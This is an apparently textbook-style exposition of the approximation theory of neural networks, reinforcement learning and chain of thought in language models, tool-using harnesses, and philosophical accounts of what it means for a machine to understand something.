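Functions in practice are usually much better behaved than the worst continuous function. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a condition under which the number of units stays manageable. A Fourier transform F writes a function as a combination of waves, where |F(ω)| is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Barron's condition is that

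C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω

is finite. This quantity is large for functions that oscillate quickly. If it is finite, some network with q units has an average squared error of order C²/q. With four times as many units, the bound on the typical error halves, and the number of inputs does not appear in the rate.

*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) explains the proof, which relies on random sampling, as opinion polls do. A function that meets the condition is, up to a constant, an average over infinitely many possible units. If we draw q of them at random and average those, the expected squared error is 1/q times that of a single draw. At least one choice of q units must do as well as the average choice, so there is a network with at most that error.

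The most important part of the result is the comparison with older methods. Suppose we fix q functions in advance, such as the powers of x, and adjust only their coefficients. For functions that meet Barron's condition, the worst-case squared error falls no faster than 1/q^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many terms, whereas Barron's bound for networks halves when the number of terms doubles. *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022) describes the same contrast, noting that every linear method suffers from the curse of dimensionality on these functions.

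*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, however, that Barron's condition becomes more restrictive as the number of inputs grows. A function of d inputs is guaranteed to meet it if it has about d/2 + 2 well-behaved derivatives, or 52 for 100 inputs. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) gives examples of functions that meet it more easily, such as low-degree polynomials and functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs.

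The rate isn't unique to neural networks either. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) reports that a sum of q waves can achieve it if we choose their frequencies to suit the target. So the advantage comes from fitting the features themselves, as a language model does, not from any special property of units that resemble neurons.

The structure of the data can also make approximation easier. Photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. For inputs that lie on a manifold, a curved surface with only a few dimensions, *Provable approximation properties for deep neural networks* (2015) gives an error rate that depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of input variables.

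### What depth adds

One hidden layer is enough in principle, but some functions need far fewer units when we use more layers. For inputs between 0 and 1, take

s(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

The function s(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives s(s(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, s(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so s(s(x)) rises and falls once. It does so again as x goes from ½ to 1. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty layers with two units each produce 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million.

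In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each ReLU unit adds only one bend, so such a network would need about a million units to compute the sawtooth function that a twenty-layer network computes with 40. Approximating the function hardly reduces the number of units needed, because a network with few bends has to cross most of the teeth in straight lines, which leaves large errors. Matus Telgarsky used sawtooth functions to prove that shallow networks of comparable size cannot approximate some deep networks.

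The gain comes from reuse, because each layer applies its operation to everything the earlier layers have produced. Whether depth helps on a particular task depends on whether the target has this kind of repeated structure. The sawtooth is one function that has it, but we can't infer from this that speech or images are similar.

### Networks as surfaces made of flat pieces

The sawtooth also illustrates a general fact. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either off, so that its output is zero, or on, so that it passes its input along unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, and its output is

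f(x) = A x + b

with fixed A and b. When a unit switches, A and b change. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and computes a different linear function in each, with no jumps at the boundaries. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) developed this into a "spline theory" of neural networks, a spline being a curve or surface made of simple pieces.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a visual example. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 24 units on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a central peak and a crater. The fitted surface has the right overall shape but consists of many small flat facets. He writes that, taken literally, "neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters", but he argues that they often achieve a limited kind of understanding.

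The same picture explains what happens outside the data. Suppose we approximate sin x between 0 and 2π by joining the points at 0, π/2, π, 3π/2 and 2π. The resulting network is

f(x) = 0.637x − 1.273 ReLU(x − π/2) + 1.273 ReLU(x − 3π/2)

where two more ReLU units can supply x itself. Within the interval the largest error is about 0.21. With 100 equal pieces instead of four, it would be below 0.0005.

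Beyond 2π there are no more bends, so the function continues in a straight line while the sine wave turns back.

| x | sin x | network with 4 pieces | network with 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 2.37 | 3.71 |
| 100 | −0.51 | 59.7 | 93.7 |

The network that fits better inside the interval does worse outside it. A trained network would bend in other places, but any ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so along any line its output eventually becomes linear. Transformers need not do this, because they contain operations such as softmax that are not piecewise linear. But for them too, a good fit on one region doesn't constrain the outputs elsewhere.

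We could avoid the problem by fitting a function of the form a sin(bx + c). It has only three parameters, and with the right values it predicts the wave at any distance. But we would have to know in advance that the target was a wave.

### Fitting every training point

If large networks can approximate anything, they can also fit the noise in their data. Hornik and colleagues proved that n hidden units are enough to match any n data points exactly. Dreyfus and colleagues illustrate the traditional warning about overfitting with two networks fitted to the same noisy measurements. The network with four hidden units (13 parameters) follows the underlying curve, while the one with eight (25 parameters) starts to "wiggle unnecessarily between the data points".

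Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this warning by taking a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes and replacing the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a truck. Because the labels were random, no method could predict new ones correctly more than about 10% of the time. The networks still reached zero errors on the training set. As Freeborn recounts, the same kind of network did well on new images when trained on the real labels. The networks were large enough to memorise the training set, so a limit on their capacity could not explain why they generalised.

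An exact fit need not be a bad one, as the three points in the first section show. We can add a very narrow tent to the least-squares line at each point, with the height of the line's residual there. The new function passes through all three points, so its loss is zero. Outside the tents it equals the line, so it doesn't shoot upwards beyond the data as the parabola through the same points did. A network with 11 ReLU units can represent this function, using 34 parameters for three data points. It has memorised the noise, but only in intervals so narrow that almost no new input will fall in them.

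So how well a model generalises depends on both the number of parameters and which of the many exact fits training picks. This choice produces a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again.

Ordinary linear regression can do the same, and in one case we can calculate it. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 200 independent, normally distributed inputs, plus noise. The sum has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.04. The first ten inputs account for 30% of the sum's variance, and the other 190 share the rest equally. We have 100 examples and use only the first p inputs. When p is above 100, many sets of coefficients fit the examples exactly, and we take the set with the smallest sum of squares. (Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the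 same set.)

| inputs used (p) | average squared error, training | average squared error, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 4.90 |
| 110 | 0 | 4.56 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.58 |

With close to 100 inputs, the regression has hardly any choice of coefficients, and they have to take extreme values to reproduce the noise. With 200, it can spread the same corrections over many small coefficients, which do little harm to predictions on new cases. The extra inputs also carry real information. The best model in the table fits its training data perfectly and has twice as many coefficients as examples.

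The explanation is less complete for deep networks. Freeborn (2026) suggests that the usual training methods "perhaps" favour simpler and more stable solutions, much as the linear example favours small coefficients. He reports a general consensus that successful networks use only a small part of their capacity for direct memorisation, although the debate continues. Some memorisation does occur alongside generalisation, since researchers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from language models.

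### Do models only interpolate?

Many people think networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. The sine example fits this view, and so does Efron's prostate example, where predictions got much worse on cases from later in the study. Some people go further and say that networks only interpolate. Whether that is true depends on what "between the data points" means when there are many inputs.

With one input variable, interpolation means predicting between the smallest and largest values in the training data. With several, it usually means predicting inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle between them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this definition and argued that in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls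 inside the hull. If so, nearly every prediction a modern network makes is extrapolation.

A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose every pixel in an image is either 0 or 1. A weighted average of two or more different images, with positive weights, has at least one pixel strictly between 0 and 1. So a new image of this kind is never a weighted average of the training images, however many there are, and it lies outside their convex hull even if it differs from one of them by a single pixel.

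But the same case suggests that the convex hull is the wrong test for extrapolation. Few people would call it extrapolation to recognise a digit after one pixel has changed. Chollet (2019) proposed that the relevant kind of interpolation is along the manifold on which the data lie. For example, if the data are points on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their convex hull, because the hull's straight edges cut across the inside of the circle. Yet the new point still lies between two neighbours along the curve. On this account, a network learns to flatten the manifold so that simple interpolation works on it.

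Freeborn thinks that both sides are probably right, because they use "interpolation" differently. Most predictions extrapolate beyond the convex hull of the training data but come close to interpolating on the manifold. This seems correct, but it makes "models only interpolate" a weaker claim than it first appears, because the network isn't given the manifold along with the data. To interpolate between two photographs of a face and get a third face, instead of a blurred mixture of pixels, a network must have found features in which faces lie near one another.

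The choice of features also determines how far a model can extrapolate. Freeborn describes an experiment by Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to copy its input, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. It succeeded on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Since 7 lies between 6 and 8, this was a failure to interpolate in the ordinary sense. Such a failure can occur when the numbers are written in binary, because every even number then ends in 0 and the training data contain no information about what to do with a final 1. A straight line fitted to the same even numbers, each entered as a single quantity, gives the right answer for every odd number and for numbers a million times larger than any in the data.

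## Is a model still a regression after reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools?

A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token each time it runs. It still does this after any further training and inside any product, so it keeps the form of a regression. But companies now train most of their models to earn rewards as well as to match text, and a chatbot or coding assistant contains much more than the model.

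People use "language model" for a base model, a model that has had further training, and a deployed system. A base model predicts how a text continues. After further training, the model still gives a probability to every possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how often each token would come next in ordinary text. The deployed system is the program that runs the model, draws tokens from its probabilities, stores conversations and operates tools. As a whole, the system answers questions, searches databases and edits files, but it doesn't predict text. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that ChatGPT is strictly an application built around a language model, and that the model itself is a function, which doesn't do anything until it is part of a larger system.

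### From matching text to earning reward

Further training usually begins with example requests and good answers to them. It changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). This training is still regression, with the same cross-entropy loss and different text.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answers. The model writes an answer of its own, and a score called the reward measures how good it is. For chatbots, the reward often comes from human judgements of which answers are better. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer or run the code, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then maximises the average reward,

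J = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a problem and y is an answer that the model itself wrote.

Reinforcement learning has a different target from text prediction. Suppose that 30% of the answers to some puzzle on the internet are right and 70% repeat a popular mistake. A base model with the lowest possible cross-entropy gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, so it would usually get the puzzle wrong. The model with the highest average reward for right answers gives the right answer a probability of 1.

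The training method changes less than the target. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes the whole answer y, which is the product of its token probabilities. The average reward on problem x is the sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all possible answers. The derivative of π is π times the derivative of ln π, so

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇ ln π(y|x)]

where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the parameters. This is the policy gradient, a "policy" being a function that chooses actions. Likelihood training follows ∇ ln π(y|x) for recorded answers. The policy gradient follows the same quantity for the model's own answers, weighted by reward. If the reward is 1 or 0, this amounts to likelihood training on whichever of its own answers were correct.

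Common algorithms also compare answers with one another. One of them, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that the model then learns nothing from such problems, which are the ones it most needs to improve on.

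In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on answers it writes itself, so every update changes the data it trains on next. When we fit a line, the data points stay fixed while the slope changes.

### The best policy under a penalty

A model that maximises reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, p:

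E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, p)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the formula for cross-entropy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best policy exactly by rewriting this expression as

β ln Z − β D(π, π*), where π*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

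Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The correct answer's weight is 0.3 × e² = 2.217, and the wrong answers together keep a weight of 0.7. The new probability of the correct answer is 2.217/2.917, or about 0.76, which gives a penalised reward of 0.54. A model that stayed at 0.3 would get 0.30. One that was always right would get 0.40, because the larger penalty for moving further from the starting model would outweigh the extra reward.

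The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The table gives the new probability for several starting points.

| probability before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.996 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000007 | 0.022 |

With a penalty, reinforcement learning is still function approximation. Its target is the starting model's distribution reweighted by reward, though nobody has recorded samples from that target. Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, but softmax gives every token some probability, so a weak enough penalty could make even a one-in-a-million answer common. In practice, such an answer would almost never appear in a group of eight samples, so training would have no chance to reward it. Some recent methods also drop the penalty, and this reweighted distribution is then no longer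 the optimum.

### Does reward training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 1% chance of solving it at k = 1 but a 92% chance at k = 256.

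*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

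With many attempts, a model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues took the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning is bounded by that of their base models. But distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger model, improved the results at every k. Distillation is ordinary likelihood training, and in this comparison it extended what the model could solve, unlike reward training.

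A small example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose that strategy A solves nine problems in ten, strategy B solves only the tenth, and a base model picks each strategy half the time. The model's pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@8 is 0.996. Training then reweights the two strategies exponentially by their average rewards, 0.9 and 0.1, with β = 0.2. Strategy A's probability rises to 0.98 and pass@1 rises to 0.89, but the model now rarely picks strategy B, so pass@8 falls to 0.91. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar model, with strategies shared across problems, and derives the same exponential reweighting.

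The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which attributes their result partly to training runs that were too short. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites ProRL's finding that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve, most of all when the starting model is weak. *AuXSpec*, which trains a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, also gives one of the clearest counterexamples. Within 256 attempts, the starting model solved 85.7% of the problems and the reward-trained model solved 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

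Other results from 2026 conflict with these. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single run on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 almost unchanged on average across five models. They then added a few worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, and repeated the process for three rounds. This raised pass@256 well above its starting level. Because the added solutions came from a teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

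| comparison | attempts (k) | change in problems solved, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Minerva, 32B model | 128 | about −9 |
| *What Broke & Why*, 14B model | 64 | −3.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary training | 256 | −0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, with teacher's solutions | 256 | +9.8 |
| *AuXSpec*, 27B model | 256 | +10.6 |

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from to find where the gains at k = 1 come from. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change came from whether the model finished in time. Where it had enough tokens, the trained model was right more often on problems that both could finish. Problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong added at most 2.1 points. Yang checked 144 physics problems that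 only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of them held up when he took more samples or read the solutions. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, which makes the small number of new solutions more striking. All 20 starting models were already reasoning models, so the study can't show what reward training adds to a plain base model.

### Sharpening and composing

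If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model, favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability might give the same gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from the base model after raising its probabilities to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more likely, gave no consistent improvement.

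They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. So the base model could already write nearly all of each solution, but its probabilities didn't identify the few choices that led to correct answers until training supplied that information.

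Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what models knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and set two kinds of problem, computing a result from a starting number and recovering the starting number from the result. They first trained one model on worked solutions that reasoned forwards, one on solutions that reasoned backwards, and one on a random mix of both. All the models got about 80% of short problems right. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. The model trained on both strategies learned which to use for each kind of problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and neither developed the strategy it hadn't been taught.

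Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more flexibility in models trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, and combined operations in structures that the training had not included.

These findings are easier to reconcile for problems with many steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail even with 256 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.99, the model completes the solution 61% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reward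 training builds new composite abilities out of sub-tasks the model can already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count the same effect as an improvement of existing strategies.

The evidence so far suggests that reward training mostly helps a model choose better among steps it can already perform and carry them out more reliably, and that in some tasks this is enough to solve new problems. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most tested them on mathematics, so the results may be a poor guide to the largest commercial models.

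### What writing out the steps adds

Reward training also lengthened the model's answers, from an average of about 3,200 tokens to 6,500 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. There is a mathematical reason why longer answers can help.

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 2 and 5. To find the ball, we follow it from place 1 to 3, then to 2, where it stays during the third swap, and finally to 5. Each step is easy, but it depends on the one before.

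A transformer that has to answer immediately runs through its layers once. Each layer can process all the swaps at the same time, but the number of layers, which limits how many operations can follow one another, doesn't grow with the number of swaps. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds rather than 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. For other tasks, such as computing the output of a large circuit of logic gates, nobody knows a shortcut of this kind.

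Computer scientists state the limit in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take majority votes and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, tracking the ball is outside TC⁰. The limit applies to a single network with a fixed number of layers that has to handle inputs of every length. It is therefore compatible with the approximation theorem of Yun and colleagues, which fixes the input's length and allows as many layers as necessary.

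Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, the next run of the network can read that position and apply just one more swap. The text works as memory, and each new token adds another run through all the layers. A network with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can perform up to 3,200 layer operations in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, works out how much written steps, usually called "chain of thought", add to what a transformer can compute. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, a transformer whose number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Chain of Thought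 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, even with numbers of limited precision, written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve sequential problems that would otherwise need more layers as the input grows. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

The proofs typically construct a transformer that writes down the state of a machine, reads it back and computes the next state. Like the approximation theorems, they show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Some also replace softmax attention with an idealised version.

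A transformer can also work in steps without writing them down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that feed their internal vectors back through the same layers. With as many repetitions as there would be written steps, these can carry out every deterministic computation that a transformer can do by writing. So the extra power comes from repeating the computation.

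Reward training changes what the regression predicts. A training example from ordinary text includes the words people wrote between a question and its answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the training data doesn't include the steps in between. The model learned from text how to write such steps, but reward training reinforces whatever steps tend to lead to correct answers, even if no person would write them.

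### Models with tools

A deployed system also performs operations outside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding program the harness. Suppose a user asks for 48,271 × 9,306. The model writes a request for a calculator. The harness detects the request, runs the calculation, adds the result, 449,209,926, to the text and runs the model again. The model has to predict that a calculator is the right tool and then copy the number, but it doesn't have to predict the digits from what it learned about multiplication.

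Tools can greatly change a system's performance without changing its parameters. Lin reports that adding search results to GPT-4's input improved its accuracy on questions about current facts by 33–49%.

The harness can also store information outside the model. No model with a limited context can fully capture Shalizi's source of 0s and 1s, but a system can do so easily if it keeps a note of whether the current run of 1s is odd or even and updates it after each symbol. The finite-order Markov description no longer fits such a system, even though the model inside it still has a finite context.

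The whole system is usually not a regression, because nobody has fitted it as a whole to recorded examples of what it should do. In principle, some function gives the probability of each output for a given input, but the system's behaviour comes from a fitted model, hand-written code and whatever the tools return.

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the model and its tools together. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) did this with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters and a search tool. Training on one collection of questions raised the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. Rewarding only exactly correct answers produced the smallest gain, even though the benchmarks were scored the same way, and giving partial credit worked better.

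In all these systems, each step is still the same kind of regression as in the base model. "Predicting text" accurately describes how the model got its initial parameters, but not the goal of later training, which is reward, or what the whole system does. When a coding assistant runs a test, reads the error message and changes a file, there is no recorded text that its next token is supposed to match.

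## What can it mean to understand something?

People can agree about everything a coding assistant does and still disagree about whether it understands the program it is editing. Some use "understand" to mean that it can do the right things with the program. Others mean that it has the right internal representation of the program, that it learned about programs in the right way, or that it has some conscious experience. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort these meanings into a framework without defending any one of them.

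### Which system, and which subject?

The framework starts from questions of the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a subject. The question "Do language models understand language?" could be about word meanings, English grammar or something else, and a model might understand one but not another.

The system needs specifying too. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, and give a human parallel for each:

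- A base system is a kind of architecture or algorithm, such as transformers in general. The parallel is the human species. (A base model is something else, since it has already gone through training on text.)
- A trained system is a particular model with fixed parameters, like the graduates of one language school.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to tools, the internet or human instructions, like graduates with pencil and paper.
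- A distributed system is a model and its resources taken as a single unit, like the scientific community.

Whether AI understands something can depend on whether we mean an architecture, a trained model, or a model with its tools. A transformer with random parameters writes gibberish, so it can't be true that all transformers understand language. When a chatbot uses a calculator to multiply, its correct answer is hardly evidence that the model alone can multiply.

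In a distributed system, understanding need not belong to any one part. Freeborn gives the example of honeybees. A bee that has found nectar encodes the nectar's direction and distance in a dance. Other bees watch several dances, in effect average them, and fly to the right place. The colony does a vector calculation that no single bee could do.

### A table and a formula

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a lookup table of observed distances for a finite list of times. EQUATION computes

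d = ½gt²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. On some test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affects the observed distances.

Suppose a ball can't fall through air faster than 30 metres per second, and LOOK-UP has entries for one, two and three seconds. We can adapt EQUATION to the Moon by replacing g with the Moon's value, 1.62, but LOOK-UP has no g to replace.

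| case | true distance (m) | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 second | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth, 2 seconds | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Earth, 3 seconds | 38.5 | 38.5 | 44.1 |
| Earth, 2.5 seconds | 27.7 | no entry | 30.7 |
| Moon, 2 seconds | 3.2 | 18.4 | 3.2 |

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on the scores but not on which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because she thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because he thinks test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION's internal structure captures something about how objects fall. More testing can't settle this, since they disagree about what the tests are evidence for.

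### Abilities, internal models and history

On Dr Benchmark's ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, among others. On one reading of his work, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, regardless of what is going on in their head.

An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, however. LOOK-UP does better if the relevant ability is answering the questions on this test, but EQUATION does better if it is predicting distances for new times, because LOOK-UP has no answer at 2.5 seconds. Most AI researchers care about new cases and treat a test score as evidence of some broader ability.

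It is hard to decide how broad that ability is. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, we might credit it with understanding falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Good performance can also mislead. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. BERT scored nearly as well as people, but words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right choice. When researchers removed such clues from the test, BERT did little better than guessing.

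Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding something means having the right internal representation of it. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP doesn't, so on this account EQUATION comes closer to understanding, even on questions where both give the same answer. But anyone who holds this account has to say which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting them in trained networks can be unreliable. A representation is also not enough without the ability to use it. If a brain scan showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that the student understood the law. Some accounts therefore require both.

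Either kind of account can add a history requirement, which requires the ability or representation to have come from the right causal contact with its subject. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that learns about a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we think the system understands only the first Alex, then we think history matters, because its abilities and representations fit both women equally well.

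For LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the history requirement favours whichever program is better connected to real falling objects. LOOK-UP's entries might come from careful measurements, which would connect it closely to particular objects but hardly to gravity in general. We aren't told where EQUATION's formula came from. For language models, the dispute is about whether text is enough of a connection. A model trained on text has never come across a strawberry, but many of the people who wrote the text have. Some philosophers think this indirect link lets the model refer to strawberries, much as we can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Others require contact through senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

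Training on synthetic data, which other models generate, can improve a model's ability while weakening the link between its training history and the world. The two can also decline together. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models eventually get worse because they lose information about the original data.

The fourth part of the framework is the experience requirement, the condition that understanding involves conscious experience. Each part calls for different evidence.

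| account or requirement | evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| ability-based | answers to new, altered and hypothetical cases |
| model-based | decoded internal states, and signs that the system uses them |
| history requirement | where the training data and labels came from |
| experience requirement | signs of consciousness, for which no widely accepted measure exists |

Evidence of understanding that works for people may not work for machines. A good score in a law exam is a reasonable sign that a student understands the law, because students who do well usually have other relevant abilities and experience. A machine might get the same score without them. On a model-based account, even the best-designed exam provides only indirect evidence of understanding.

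### What philosophers have required

Most philosophical work on understanding is about people, and much of it begins by comparing understanding with knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains, you can know that it is raining by opening your eyes, even if you know little else about rain. Understanding seems to involve connections. To understand why your coffee spilled, you connect the spill with something else, such as your knee hitting the table.

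Many philosophers define understanding as grasping connections. Catherine Elgin argues that much of what science and art achieve is understanding of this kind, which a list of known facts would leave out. But philosophers disagree about where the connections are. For Jonathan Kvanvig, they are explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, which together form a coherent body. For Stephen Grimm, they are relations of dependence in the world, such as rust's dependence on moisture. This difference matters for language models because a model could conceivably capture how statements about rust fit together without capturing anything about metal.

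One objection to Kvanvig's version is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Grimm's version avoids this by requiring the connections to be real, but both use the metaphor "grasp". If grasping a connection just means believing it exists, someone could do it by memorising a textbook.

James Woodward's work suggests a replacement for the metaphor. Grasping how something works means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A person who understands falling objects can work out what would happen on the Moon, and also knows that painting the ball red would change nothing. LOOK-UP fails the Moon question. But this test suits some subjects better than others. We can understand why there is no largest prime number, even though there could not have been one.

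On Alison Hills's account, understanding why something is so requires control over the explanation. Someone who understands why a house burned down can follow an explanation of the fire, give one in their own words, infer the outcome from its cause, and do the same for similar fires. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives a standard example of someone who lacks this control. An adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because the child can't explain how faulty wiring starts fires.

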